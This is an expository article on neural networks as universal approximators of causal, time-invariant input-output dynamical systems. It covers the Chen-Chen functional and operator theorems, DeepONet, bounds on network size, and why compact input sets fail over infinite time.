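# Neural networks as approximators of input-output dynamical systems with approximately finite memory

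## What does it mean to approximate a dynamical system?

A dynamical system is one whose present behaviour depends on its past. For example, the temperature of a room depends on the heater's power now and an hour ago. Engineers often describe such a system as a rule that takes an input signal (power over time) and returns an output signal (temperature over time). Approximating the system means finding another rule, easier to compute or to fit to data, whose output stays close to the true output for every input of interest. Here the other rule is a neural network, a function built from many simple units, each of which applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

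The question is older than neural networks. As Grigoryeva and Ortega recount in *Echo state networks are universal* (2018), Fréchet and Volterra showed about a century ago that finite Volterra series, which are roughly polynomials whose variables are signals, can approximate continuous rules of this sort over finite time intervals. Norbert Wiener's school at MIT extended the work in the 1950s, still for finite intervals. Boyd and Chua extended the results to infinite time in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series* (1985), and from the early 1990s Irwin Sandberg and others applied the approximation theorems for neural networks to the problem.

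### Signals, maps and functionals

A signal assigns a number to every moment. In continuous time it is a function of a real variable. In discrete time, which is simpler and is the usual setting below, it is a sequence of numbers u(t) with t an integer. An input-output map F turns a whole signal u into another signal Fu, whose value at time t is (Fu)(t). Boyd and Chua call such a map an operator, and Grigoryeva and Ortega call it a filter. A functional instead turns a whole signal into a single number. Boyd and Chua complained in 1985 that some writers said "functional" when they meant an operator.

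One small system will serve as the example throughout. The leaky average is

y(t) = (1−λ) Σ λ^s u(t−s), summed over lags s = 0, 1, 2, …

with λ = 0.9 and inputs between −1 and 1. The current input has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and an input from ten steps ago still has a weight of about 0.035. The weights add up to 1, so the output also stays between −1 and 1. The same system has a shorter description, y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + 0.1 u(t): keep nine tenths of the old output and add a tenth of the new input. Its continuous-time relative is the low-pass filter τ dy/dt = −y + u, a standard example in Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026), in *State-space fading memory*.

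Nearly all the theory concerns maps that are causal and time-invariant. A map F is causal if its output at time t depends only on inputs up to t, so that (Fu)(t) = (Fv)(t) whenever the inputs u and v agree at every time up to t. A map is time-invariant if delaying the input by k steps delays the output by k steps and changes nothing else. The leaky average is causal because it uses no negative lags, and time-invariant because its weights depend only on the lag. The map that outputs u(t+1) is not causal. The map that outputs t·u(t) is causal but not time-invariant, since the same input produces a larger response if it arrives later.

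Boyd and Chua let signals extend infinitely far into the past, while Hanson and Raginsky (2019), in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps by Temporal Convolutional Nets*, start time at t = 0 and treat everything earlier as zero. Under the second convention, time invariance also requires that delaying an input produce zero output during the delay, so a system must output zero until its first nonzero input, as the leaky average does.

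### Recovering the map from one functional

If a system is causal and time-invariant, the functional that gives its output at time 0 determines its output at every time.

To build this functional, take any past v = (…, v(−2), v(−1), v(0)). Continue it into the future in any way at all, apply F, and read off the output at time 0. Call the result F₀(v). By causality the choice of future makes no difference, so F₀ is well defined. To get back from F₀ to the output at some other time t, slide the signal u along until time t sits at 0, throw away everything after 0, and apply F₀ to what is left:

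(Fu)(t) = F₀(…, u(t−2), u(t−1), u(t)).

Because the system is time-invariant, the same F₀ applies at every time. For the leaky average, F₀(v) is 0.1 times the sum of 0.9^s v(−s), and the formula above moves this weighted sum along the signal.

Grigoryeva and Ortega write out the conversions between maps and functionals in discrete time and check that they are inverses, so causal time-invariant maps correspond one to one with functionals of the past. Bainier and colleagues note that a causal map F determines its functional F₀, but F₀ determines F only if F is also time-invariant. For example, the map that sends u(t) to t·u(t) is causal but not time-invariant. Its output at time 0 is always zero, so it has the same functional as the map whose output is always zero.

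An approximation problem about infinitely many output values therefore becomes a problem about one real-valued function, though a function with an unusual argument.

### The classical theorem for feedforward networks

For ordinary functions of n real variables the problem has a well-known answer. A feedforward network passes numbers from input to output with no loops. With one hidden layer of k units it computes

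c₁σ(w₁·x − θ₁) + … + cₖσ(wₖ·x − θₖ),

where x is the vector of n inputs, each wᵢ is a vector of weights, each θᵢ is a threshold, the cᵢ are output coefficients, and σ is the activation function, the same for every unit. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, proved that such networks can approximate any continuous function when σ is a sigmoid, a bounded function that rises steadily. The definitive version came from Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. For continuous activations it reads as follows.

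**Universal approximation theorem.** Let the activation function σ be continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every compact set K in n-dimensional space, every continuous function g on K and every ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output differs from g(x) by less than ε for all x in K. The conclusion is false if σ is a polynomial.

A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. In n-dimensional space, a set is compact when it is closed and bounded, so the cube of all vectors with entries between −1 and 1, inclusive, is compact. The approximation is uniform, meaning that ε bounds the largest error anywhere on K rather than the average.

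If σ is a polynomial of degree 3, every unit computes a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the inputs, and so does any sum of units, so adding more units does not let the network approximate every continuous function. To see why a non-polynomial σ works, take one input x and a smooth σ. The difference between σ((w+h)x − θ) and σ(wx − θ), divided by h, is a network with two units, and as h shrinks it approaches x times the derivative of σ at wx − θ. Repeating this k times and setting w = 0 gives x^k times the k-th derivative of σ at −θ. Since σ is not a polynomial, some threshold θ makes that derivative nonzero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem every continuous function on a closed interval. Leshno and colleagues extend this to rougher activations by smoothing them, and to n variables by using sums of functions that each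 vary in one direction only. The result can fail without thresholds, because units with σ(x) = sin(x) then produce only odd functions, and no sum of odd functions comes close to cos(x) on [−1, 1].

The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists but gives no method for finding its weights. The number of units may have to grow as ε shrinks, and no single width is guaranteed to work for every target (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling*, call results of this type density results and distinguish them from rate estimates, which bound the error achievable with a given number of units.

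Rate estimates need some measure of how sharply the target function varies. A common choice is the modulus of continuity,

ω(δ) = the largest value of |g(x) − g(x′)| over all x and x′ in K whose entries differ by at most δ.

For every continuous function on a compact set, ω(δ) falls to zero as δ does, but it may fall slowly. For the leaky average, ω(δ) = δ. Its weights add up to 1, so moving every input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01. If a system amplified the leaky average a hundredfold, ω(δ) would be 100δ, and getting the output to within 0.01 would require knowing the inputs to within 0.0001. Hanson and Raginsky use ω to bound the size of their networks.

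### One instant, a finite interval, or all time

The classical theorem does not yet apply to a dynamical system, because the output is not a function of a fixed number n of variables. The functional F₀ of the leaky average takes the whole past as its argument, which is infinitely many numbers. If time starts at zero, the output at time t depends on only t+1 numbers, but this count grows with t, so the theorem gives a separate network for each t. The results one can hope to prove depend on which outputs the network has to match. The literature contains three such targets, which are often conflated.

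The weakest requirement is to approximate the output at one instant. The network must then approximate a functional, with its value within ε of F₀(v) for every past v in some set. Tasks that turn a sequence into a single answer, such as judging the sentiment of a review, have this form. Universal approximation theorems for functionals replace the weighted sum w·x with a linear functional of the signal. *Universal approximation theorem for neural networks* (Ismailov, 2024) gives a recent one that covers sequences and functions as inputs.

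A more demanding goal is to approximate the output at every time from 0 to some fixed T. In discrete time this is still a finite-dimensional problem. *Sessa* (2026), a paper on a neural architecture for sequences, states that if a causal map is continuous on a compact set of sequences of length T, then its output at each step is a continuous function of the inputs up to that step. For 100 steps of the leaky average, started from rest, this gives 100 functions of 1, 2, …, 100 variables, and the classical theorem applies to each of them. The result guarantees nothing about step 101. Boyd and Chua found such results unsatisfying for engineering because they exclude inputs as ordinary as a periodic signal that starts at t = 0 and never stops.

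The strongest requirement is to approximate the output for all time. One network, fixed in advance, must satisfy |(Fu)(t) − (Gu)(t)| < ε for every input u in the set and every t, where G is the network's input-output map. Approximation on a finite interval is a weaker requirement because one chooses the network after choosing T, so the network can be larger for larger T.

Approximating a system up to a fixed time T can be much easier than approximating it for all time. Suppose that an approximation to the leaky average's update, y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + 0.1 u(t), makes an error of 0.001 at each step. Each error shrinks by a tenth at every later step, so the total error never exceeds 0.001 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.01. If the update of a running total, z(t) = z(t−1) + u(t), has errors of the same size, all with the same sign, the total is off by 0.1 after 100 steps and by 1 after 1,000. Making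 each step more accurate can keep this error within any given tolerance up to time T, but any constant nonzero error per step eventually exceeds the tolerance. The two systems differ in how long the past affects the output, which is why every all-time theorem below includes a condition on memory.

Time invariance can extend an approximation at one instant to all time. If a network approximates F₀ within ε on every past that the inputs can have at any moment, then applying the network to the input's past at each moment keeps the error within ε at all times. However, Boyd and Chua observed that a set of pasts large enough for this is generally not compact in the ordinary sense.

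### Maps from inputs, and trajectories without them

Many papers with "dynamical systems" in the title prove results about something other than input-output systems. In *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, Funahashi and Nakamura showed that a continuous-time recurrent network with some hidden units and a suitable starting state can approximate any finite-time trajectory of a given n-dimensional system. That system has no input, so its starting state determines its trajectory. The function to approximate gives the rate of change at each state and has n variables, so the classical theorem applies directly. According to *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (2015), Chow and Li extended the theory to systems with inputs in 2000.

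Neither kind of result implies the other. A network that follows one trajectory without inputs is not guaranteed to respond correctly to an input signal, and a network can match every output of a system while its internal states look nothing like the system's. Hanson and Raginsky point out that adding unstable states to a model can leave its input-output map unchanged. Bishop goes further than input-output approximation, using recurrent networks to follow the trajectories of random systems with random inputs, uniformly in time. But the theorems discussed here concern only inputs and outputs, not internal states.

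### Windows and feedback

Two sorts of network can play the part of the approximator. A feedforward network on a window computes

y(t) = f(u(t−m), …, u(t−1), u(t)),

with the same f at every t. This is a temporal convolutional network, and since f has m+1 variables, the classical theorem covers it. A recurrent network has feedback: it keeps an internal state x(t), updates it by x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and reads the output from the state. In the standard version each component of the new state is one unit, with σ applied to a weighted sum of the old state and the input.

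Any window network is also a recurrent one. Hanson and Raginsky write it as a tapped delay line, a state that stores the last m inputs and moves each along one place per step. The converse is false. A recurrent network can compute the leaky average by storing a single number, but a window network can never reproduce it exactly, because it leaves out inputs older than m steps, which always have some weight in the average.

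In exchange, the window network computes each output separately, so an error at one step cannot affect the next. It can also process many positions of the window in parallel, whereas a recurrent network must process the signal in order. Hanson and Raginsky give this as the practical reason for the shift towards convolutional models of sequences.

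## How can a neural network approximate a function of a whole signal?

Chen and Chen (1993), in *Approximations of continuous functionals by neural networks with application to dynamic systems*, extended the classical theorem from functions of n numbers to functionals of signals of finite length. They proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous functional on a compact set of such signals as closely as desired. If no signal in the set can vary too quickly, a finite list of samples determines each one almost completely, and the classical theorem applies to functions of those samples.

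### The theorem for functionals

Let C[a,b] be the set of continuous signals on the time interval from a to b, and let the distance between two signals u and v be the largest value of |u(t) − v(t)| on that interval. A functional f is continuous if, for every signal u, f(v) is close to f(u) whenever v is close enough to u.

The theorem also requires the activation function σ to be a Tauber-Wiener function, which means that sums of the form Σ cᵢσ(wᵢt + θᵢ) can approximate every continuous function of one variable t on every closed interval. The term comes from Chen and Chen (1995), in *Universal approximation to nonlinear operators by neural networks with arbitrary activation functions*. Ismailov (2026) gives a proof of the theorem in *Topological DeepONets and a generalization of the Chen-Chen operator approximation theorem*. For signals on an interval, the theorem is as follows.

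**Functional approximation theorem.** Let V be a compact set in C[a,b], let f be a continuous functional on V, and let σ be a continuous Tauber-Wiener function. Then for every ε > 0 there are sample times x₁, …, xₖ in [a,b], a number of units N, and real numbers cᵢ, ξᵢⱼ and θᵢ such that

|f(u) − Σᵢ cᵢ σ(Σⱼ ξᵢⱼ u(xⱼ) + θᵢ)| < ε for every u in V.

The inner sum runs over the k samples and the outer sum over the N units. So the approximator is an ordinary feedforward network whose inputs are the values of the signal at k fixed times. The times and weights are the same for every signal in V.

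Compactness is a stronger condition in C[a,b] than in n-dimensional space, where every closed and bounded set is compact. By the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem, a closed set of signals in C[a,b] is compact exactly when it is bounded and equicontinuous. Equicontinuity means that for every δ > 0 there is a single time h > 0 such that no signal in the set changes by δ or more within a time h. For example, the signals with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1 in magnitude form a compact set, because none can change by more than h in a time h.

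The theorem fails on the set of all continuous signals between −1 and 1, which is closed and bounded but not equicontinuous. For example, suppose a network approximates the functional f(u) = ∫₀¹ u(t)² dt using only samples of u at times 0, 1/100, 2/100, …, 1. The signal sin(200πt) is zero at all of these times, so the network must give it the same output as the zero signal. But f is 1/2 for the sine wave and 0 for the zero signal. A finer grid does not help, because a faster sine wave is zero at every point of that grid too.

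### Why samples are enough

The most direct proof replaces each signal with a broken line drawn through its samples. Suppose the tolerance is ε.

The first step in the proof is to find how accurately a signal must be known to determine f to within ε/2. Continuity alone gives a tolerance δ for each signal, but these tolerances may have no positive lower bound. Because V is compact, a single δ works for all signals in V, and this is the first use of compactness. However, the broken line through the samples of a signal u in V may lie outside V, where f may be undefined. By Tietze's extension theorem, a continuous real-valued functional on a closed subset of C[a,b] extends continuously to all of C[a,b]. The theorem applies to f because V is compact and therefore closed. After f is extended, a single δ can be chosen that works for every u in V and every continuous signal within δ of u.

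Compactness also makes the signals in V equicontinuous, so there is a grid spacing h so small that no signal in V changes by δ or more within a time h. Let u_h be the broken line through the samples of u on this grid. At any time t, u_h(t) lies between the two neighbouring samples. Both are within δ of u(t), so u_h(t) is too. Hence f(u_h) differs from f(u) by less than ε/2, and the same grid works for every u in V.

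The value f(u_h) depends only on the samples. For any numbers z₀, …, zₘ, let g(z₀, …, zₘ) be the value of f on the broken line with these heights at the grid points. Changing each height by at most δ changes the line by at most δ everywhere, so g is a continuous function of m+1 real variables.

Compactness is needed a third time because the classical theorem applies only on a compact set of vectors. Since V is bounded, every sample of every signal in V lies between −B and B for some number B. The vectors with entries in that range form a compact cube, and the classical theorem gives a network within ε/2 of g on this cube. Given the samples of u, this network's output is within ε of f(u).

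Without boundedness, the last step can fail even for constant signals. The set of all real constant signals is equicontinuous, but the functional f(u) = u(a)² is unbounded on it, since it takes the value c² on the signal with constant value c. A network with bounded units has bounded output, so it cannot match f on the whole set.

Ismailov's proof takes the steps in a different order. It first approximates f by a weighted sum of exponentials e^ℓ(u), where each ℓ is a continuous linear functional, a generalisation of the weighted sum w·x. Such sums can approximate every continuous functional on V by the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, mainly because the product of two exponentials is another exponential and because, for any two different signals, some linear functional takes different values on them. Each exponential depends only on the single number ℓ(u), so a few units can approximate it by the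 Tauber-Wiener property. The last step replaces each ℓ(u) with a finite weighted sum of values of u. On C[a,b], every ℓ is a kind of weighted integral of u, and equicontinuity ensures that such a sum can approximate the integral accurately for all of V at once. The earlier steps don't use samples, so they also work for inputs that have no values at individual times.

### An example with numbers

We consider signals on [0,1] with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. The function f(u) = ∫u(t)² dt gives the energy of a signal u. We use a grid of spacing h.

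At a fraction a of the way through a gap between two samples, the broken line gives weight 1−a to the left sample and a to the right one. The left sample is at most ah away from u(t), and the right sample at most (1−a)h. The line is therefore within 2a(1−a)h of the signal, which is never more than h/2. For the energy,

|∫u² − ∫u_h²| ≤ ∫|u − u_h| · |u + u_h| ≤ (h/2) · 2 = h,

because neither u nor u_h exceeds 1 in size. With h = 0.01, the 101 samples at 0, 0.01, …, 1 determine the energy of every signal in the set to within 0.01.

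This number of samples is the right order of magnitude. The constant signal 1 has the same samples as a signal that equals 1 at every grid point and dips to 1 − h/2 halfway between. Their energies differ by about h/2, but any function of the samples gives the same value for both, so it is wrong by at least about h/4 on at least one of them. As a result, no network that reads 25 or fewer evenly spaced samples can reach an accuracy of 0.01.

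On a gap with end values p and q, the squared broken line has integral h(p² + pq + q²)/3, which equals h/6 times (p+q)² + p² + q². So g is a weighted sum of squares, each the square of one sample or of the sum of two neighbouring samples. A network can approximate each square with a piecewise linear curve built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x). With 20 units per square, the errors add up to at most 0.0025. Halving the grid spacing to 0.005 leaves room for this error, so 201 samples and about 8,000 units give the energy of every signal in the set to within 0.0075.

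### Signals with jumps

Continuous signals exclude a heater that someone switches on at full power. The 1993 paper also covers compact sets in L^p[a,b], the space of signals for which ∫|u|^p is finite, with distance (∫|u − v|^p)^(1/p). Two signals at distance zero may still differ at individual times, so the value u(xⱼ) is not well defined and a network cannot take it as an input. For 1 ≤ p < ∞, Ismailov's version has the network read integrals instead:

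|f(u) − Σᵢ cᵢ σ(∫u(t)gᵢ(t) dt + θᵢ)| < ε for every u in V,

where the gᵢ are fixed weighting functions. One can choose each gᵢ to be constant on short cells of time, so that the network receives the average of the signal over each cell. This works because, on a compact set, replacing every signal with its cell averages moves all of them by less than δ once the cells are short enough. The rest of the earlier proof then goes through as before.

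The heater is an example where L^p works better than C[a,b]. Suppose its signal is 0 before a switching time τ and 1 afterwards, with τ anywhere in [a,b]. These signals are not in C[a,b], and the largest difference between any two of them is 1, however close their switching times. In L^p, the distance between signals with switching times τ and τ′ is |τ − τ′|^(1/p), which shrinks to zero as the times come together, and the whole family is compact.

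The function f must be continuous in the L^p distance. With p = 2, the signal's energy meets this condition on a compact set, but its peak value does not, because a very narrow spike can raise the peak by 1 while barely changing the signal in L^p.

### Which activation functions work

The Tauber-Wiener condition concerns functions of one variable, but the network must approximate a function g of many samples. Exponentials reduce this problem to one variable. Sums of terms e^(w·z) approximate every continuous function of a vector z on a cube, and each term depends only on the number w·z. An activation that can approximate e^t on an interval can therefore approximate every such term.

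Chen and Chen proved in 1995 that a continuous function in S′(R), the space of tempered distributions, is a Tauber-Wiener function if and only if it is not a polynomial. Membership in S′(R) limits how fast a function can grow. The space contains every continuous function that grows no faster than some power of |x|, including the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the ReLU. The exponential e^x is not in S′(R), but it is still a Tauber-Wiener function because sums of exponentials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. The theorem of Leshno and colleagues gives the same criterion for all continuous functions, so the growth condition is unnecessary.

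In a companion paper, *Approximation capability to functions of several variables, nonlinear functionals, and operators*, Chen and Chen (1995) studied radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds to the distance between the input and a centre instead of to a weighted sum. They found that an activation function qualifies for such a network exactly when it is not an even polynomial. Odd powers of the distance, such as the distance itself, therefore qualify, but even powers are polynomials in the coordinates and fail as polynomial activations do in the classical theorem.

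### From one output value to a whole output signal

The 1993 theorem applies to the output of a dynamical system at any particular time, and each time may need its own network. The 1995 paper shows how to approximate the output "as a whole (not at a fixed point)" by giving a single network the output time as an extra input.

**Operator approximation theorem.** Let K₁ be a compact set in a Banach space and K₂ a compact set in d-dimensional space. Let V be a compact set in C(K₁), let G be a continuous operator from V to C(K₂), and let σ be a continuous Tauber-Wiener function. Then for every ε > 0 there are points x₁, …, xᵣ in K₁, numbers of terms p and n, real numbers cₖᵢ, ξₖᵢⱼ, θₖᵢ and ζₖ, and vectors ωₖ such that

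|(Gu)(y) − Σₖ Σᵢ cₖᵢ σ(Σⱼ ξₖᵢⱼ u(xⱼ) + θₖᵢ) σ(ωₖ·y + ζₖ)| < ε

for every u in V and every y in K₂.

A Banach space is a space with a notion of length in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close together has a limit. For a dynamical system on a finite time interval, K₁ and K₂ can both be that interval and y is the output time. Each term is the product of a factor that depends only on the samples of the input u and a factor that depends only on the output time y.

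When K₂ is an interval, the theorem follows from the functional theorem. Since V is compact and G is continuous, the set of all outputs Gu is compact, hence equicontinuous. We can therefore choose a grid of output times y₁, …, yₚ so that, for every u in V, the broken line through the values (Gu)(yₖ) stays close to Gu. Each map from u to (Gu)(yₖ) is a continuous functional, so by the functional theorem a network aₖ(u) can approximate it. The broken line is the sum of the terms (Gu)(yₖ)hₖ(y), where hₖ is a triangular function that equals 1 at yₖ and 0 at the other grid points. When we replace each (Gu)(yₖ) with aₖ(u), the errors of the p networks do not accumulate, because the triangles are nonnegative and add up to 1 at every y. Sums of units σ(ωy + ζ) can approximate each triangle, and multiplying out gives the two-factor formula.

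Ismailov's proof for general K₂ has the same structure. It covers the compact set of outputs with finitely many small neighbourhoods, approximates one output in each, and blends the approximations with weights that vary continuously from one neighbourhood to the next.

The formula does not take advantage of causality or time invariance when G has these properties. The input factor uses samples from the whole interval, including times after y, so the approximator need not be causal even when G is. Its output will still be within ε of the true output, but one cannot compute it as the signal arrives. The formula also treats y as a coordinate and fits the response at each part of the interval separately, even when G is time-invariant. Both K₁ and K₂ are compact, so the theorem covers only a finite stretch of time.

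### DeepONet and the later theorems

The operator theorem attracted new interest about 25 years later, when researchers began to train networks to solve differential equations. In *DeepONet* (2019), Lu and colleagues turned the two-factor formula into a practical architecture. A branch network takes the input's values at fixed sensor locations and returns p numbers, a trunk network takes the output location y and also returns p numbers, and the output is the sum of their products. Both networks can have many layers, whereas each factor in the 1995 formula has only one. The theorem also holds for any families of branch and trunk networks that can approximate all continuous functions on the relevant compact sets.

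*DeepONet* also uses broken lines to work out how many sensors are needed for a system that obeys a differential equation ds/dt = g(s, u, t). Suppose changing the state s and the input u changes g by at most c times the sum of the two changes. If the broken line is within κ of the input, the error r in the state grows at a rate of at most c(r + κ), so after time T it is at most κ(e^(cT) − 1). With c = 1, this bound is about 1.7κ after one unit of time and 22,000κ after ten. For inputs with slope at most 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 over ten units of time would then take about 11 million sensors.

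This general bound is often far too pessimistic because it has to allow for systems that amplify old errors. In the low-pass filter ds/dt = −s + u, the term −s damps old errors, so the error in the state never exceeds κ. A sample spacing of 0.02 is then enough for an accuracy of 0.01 over any finite T, although the number of samples still grows in proportion to T.

Lanthaler and colleagues argue in *Error estimates for DeepOnets* (2021) that the assumptions of continuity and, above all, compactness exclude most examples of practical interest. Signals drawn from a Gaussian random process, for instance, have no fixed upper bound. Their universal approximation theorem replaces the compact set with a probability distribution over inputs and requires the operator only to be measurable, a much weaker condition than continuity. As Ismailov notes, the theorem uses a weaker measure of error. It bounds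 the root-mean-square error over the distribution, so the network may be badly wrong on rare inputs. The older theorem is still the relevant one for someone who needs a guarantee on every input in a set.

Other recent work allows a wider range of inputs. In Ismailov's theorem the input can belong to any locally convex space, including spaces of test functions that have no single notion of length. The network receives the input through finitely many continuous linear functionals, which act as sensors. Ismailov's earlier *On shallow feedforward neural networks with inputs from a topological space* (2025) is more general, letting each hidden unit apply σ to a function from a chosen family on a general topological space. *Universal Approximation of Continuous Functionals on Compact Subsets via Linear Measurements* (2026) treats several inputs from a Hilbert space, a space with an inner product,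 and allows a different scalar function in each unit. Its proof again uses compactness to reduce the problem to finitely many dimensions. Finitely many small balls cover the set, and a projection onto a finite-dimensional subspace keeps enough information to distinguish them.

The usual theorem fixes a compact set V and then finds a sequence of networks that converges to f on V, so a different V may require a different sequence. *New Universal Operator Approximation Theorem for Encoder-Decoder Architectures* (Gödeke and Fernsel, 2026) proves that, for DeepONets and many related architectures, there is a single sequence that converges to f uniformly on every compact set. Gödeke and Fernsel knew of only one earlier result of this kind, for certain networks between Hilbert spaces.

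For a functional f that is continuous on all of C[a,b], the broken-line proof yields such a sequence. For each n, we sample the signal at n+1 evenly spaced points and choose a network that is within 1/n of the corresponding function g on the cube of vectors with entries between −n and n. Any compact set V is bounded, so its samples lie inside the cube once n is large enough. V is also equicontinuous, so the broken lines converge to the signals uniformly on V. The networks therefore converge to f uniformly on V, even though we chose them without reference to V. How large n must be for a given accuracy still depends on V.

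This property does not follow from the usual theorem alone. It would in n-dimensional space, because the cubes of side 2, 4, 6, … centred at zero eventually contain any given compact set, and one can choose the k-th network to be accurate on the k-th cube. In C[a,b], however, for any sequence of compact sets K₁, K₂, …, there is a compact set that fits inside none of them. No Kₙ contains a full ball around the zero signal, so for each n there is a signal uₙ outside Kₙ of size at most 1/n. These signals converge to zero, so together with the zero signal they form a compact set that no Kₙ contains. Gödeke and Fernsel show that, for every infinite-dimensional normed input space, some families of approximators have the usual property without the stronger one.

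### How large must the network be?

The energy example needed about 8,000 units, but energy is an unusually simple functional. In the worst case, a continuous functional needs far more, and no architecture can avoid this unless the functional or the signals are restricted.

To see why, we can divide [0,1] into 49 equal cells and let a signal form either a small peak or a small trough in each cell, with slope 1 up and down and height 1/98. There are 2⁴⁹ such signals, and any two of them differ by 1/49 somewhere. We can then assign each signal the value 1/98 or −1/98 in any pattern. Every pattern extends to a functional that never changes by more than the signal does, so these functionals are all quite smooth. But two different patterns disagree by 1/49, or about 0.0204, on at least one signal, so no network can be within 0.01 of both. The network's parameters must therefore be able to encode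 which of the 2^(2⁴⁹) patterns is the target, which takes at least 2⁴⁹ bits, roughly 560 trillion.

Mhaskar and Hahm (1997), in *Neural Networks for Functional Approximation and System Identification*, established lower bounds of this sort without counting bits. Their bounds apply to any approximation process that depends continuously on a given number of parameters. Some such condition is needed, since a single real number of unlimited precision could encode an entire pattern. Zhou, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Operators for Nonlinear Functionals on RKHS*, write out the bound for networks with a smooth sigmoid-type activation and N parameters:

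largest error ≥ C(log N)^(−βλ/d).

Here d is the number of variables of the input signal, which is 1 for a signal in time, and β measures the smoothness of the signals. Changing the signal by δ changes the functional's value by at most a constant times δ^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Solving for N shows that an error of ε requires at least exp(c ε^(−d/(βλ))) parameters in the worst case. With d, β and λ all equal to 1, this is exp(c/ε), so halving the error squares the bound. If an error of 0.1 required 1,000 parameters, 0.05 would require a million and 0.025 a trillion.

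Mhaskar and Hahm also constructed networks that almost achieve the bound, using a simple training procedure without iterative optimisation. The sampling proof suggests why a matching construction is possible. Determining each slope-limited signal takes on the order of 1/ε samples, and a table that lists g on a grid of side ε in that many dimensions has about (1/ε)^(1/ε) = exp((1/ε) log(1/ε)) entries. This exceeds the lower bound only by a logarithmic factor in the exponent. *Error estimates for DeepOnets* also gives a heuristic argument that exponential growth is unavoidable for general operators whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in input.

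A network needs considerably fewer parameters when the signals are smoother, because fewer samples determine each signal. Zhou and colleagues study networks that read point samples of signals from reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, spaces of functions in which the value at a point depends continuously on the function. For signals with a finite degree of smoothness, the number of parameters that they show is enough still grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. For one class of infinitely smooth signals in time, generated by the inverse multiquadric kernel, exp(C(log 1/ε)²) parameters are enough. This grows faster than any power of 1/ε but far more slowly than exp(c/ε).

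Taking more samples does not always help in these constructions. More samples describe the signal better, but each one adds a dimension to the function that the network must approximate, and that function may also become more sensitive to its inputs. This sensitivity is why Zhou and colleagues obtain a larger bound for signals from the Gaussian kernel, which are smoother still but less stable to reconstruct from samples. The larger bound is due to the method of construction, since a method that exploits knowledge of the Gaussian kernel needs only exp(C(log 1/ε)²) parameters for these signals too.

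## Why is a compact set of inputs not enough for all time?

The operator theorem of Chen and Chen and the older results on Volterra series cover only a finite stretch of time. Boyd and Chua cite a theorem from Wilson Rugh's textbook on nonlinear systems as a typical example of the older results. It applies to a causal, time-invariant map that is continuous on a compact set of inputs over the interval from 0 to T. For every ε > 0, some finite Volterra series stays within ε of the map's output for every input in the set and every time up to T.

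Boyd and Chua objected to three restrictions in results of this kind: the inputs are nonzero only on a finite interval, they belong to a compact set, and the approximation holds only up to time T. A sine wave that starts at t = 0 and never stops is nonzero on an infinite interval, and no choice of T covers its whole output. Rugh had also complained that compactness "rules out many of the more natural choices" for the set of inputs. The restrictions all arise because the proofs rely on the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, which requires a compact set, and compact sets of signals are much easier to find on a finite interval.

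### Signals that recede into the past

An approximation to the functional F₀ works for all time if it is accurate on every past that ever arises. This requires a set of pasts that is closed under shifts, meaning that if the set contains a signal, it also contains the same signal moved further back, with the later inputs added at the end. Such sets are rarely compact when the distance between two signals is the largest difference between them at any time.

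Boyd and Chua show this with a tent-shaped signal. In its simplest form it is u₀(t) = max(0, 1 − |t|), which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. At time n, the peak lies n units back, and the past is

vₙ(t) = max(0, 1 − |t + n|) for t ≤ 0.

Any two of these pasts, vₙ and vₘ with n ≠ m, are a distance of 1 apart, because vₙ equals 1 and vₘ equals 0 at t = −n. The members of a convergent sequence get arbitrarily close to each other, so no subsequence of v₁, v₂, v₃, … converges.

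These tents all have values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1. The Arzelà-Ascoli theorem would guarantee a convergent subsequence on a finite interval, but on an infinite past a signal can keep moving away without getting smaller. The same argument applies to every nonzero signal of finite duration, so no shift-closed set that contains such a signal is compact.

The sine wave that starts at t = 0 causes the same problem. After k full periods, its past is k periods of a sine wave preceded by zeros. Pasts with different values of k differ by 1 at some point where only one of them is oscillating. By contrast, a sine wave that has always been running has a compact set of pasts, because they differ only in phase and the phases form a circle. Boyd and Chua mention almost periodic signals, such as the sum of two sine waves with unrelated frequencies, as a wider class of exceptions. The shifts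 of any such signal, together with their limits, form a compact set.

### The peak-hold counterexample

One might hope that a compact set of inputs would be enough, even if the pasts that they produce do not form a compact set. Boyd and Chua rule this out with the peak-hold map, which outputs the largest input so far:

(Pu)(t) = the supremum of u(τ) over all τ ≤ t.

This map is causal and time-invariant. It is also continuous, since changing every value of the input by at most δ changes the largest value by at most δ. The leaky average satisfies the same bound.

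When the input is the tent u₀, the correct output is 0 until t = −1, rises to 1 at t = 0 and stays at 1. Suppose any network computes its output from a window covering the last m units of time, with the same weights at every moment. Before t = −1 the window contains only zeros, and the network outputs some number c. After t = m + 1 the tent has left the window, which again contains only zeros, so the network outputs c again. Since the correct output is 0 in the early period and 1 in the late one, the errors are |c| and |1 − c|, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

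A longer window only delays the failure, and adding units does not even delay it. A system that always outputs 1/2 has a largest error of exactly 1/2 on the tent, so no window network does better than this constant system.

Boyd and Chua prove the result for every approximator with fading memory, which is defined below. Every finite Volterra series has this property. The output of such an approximator need not return exactly to c after the tent, but it tends to c as the tent recedes into the past, so the bound of 1/2 still holds.

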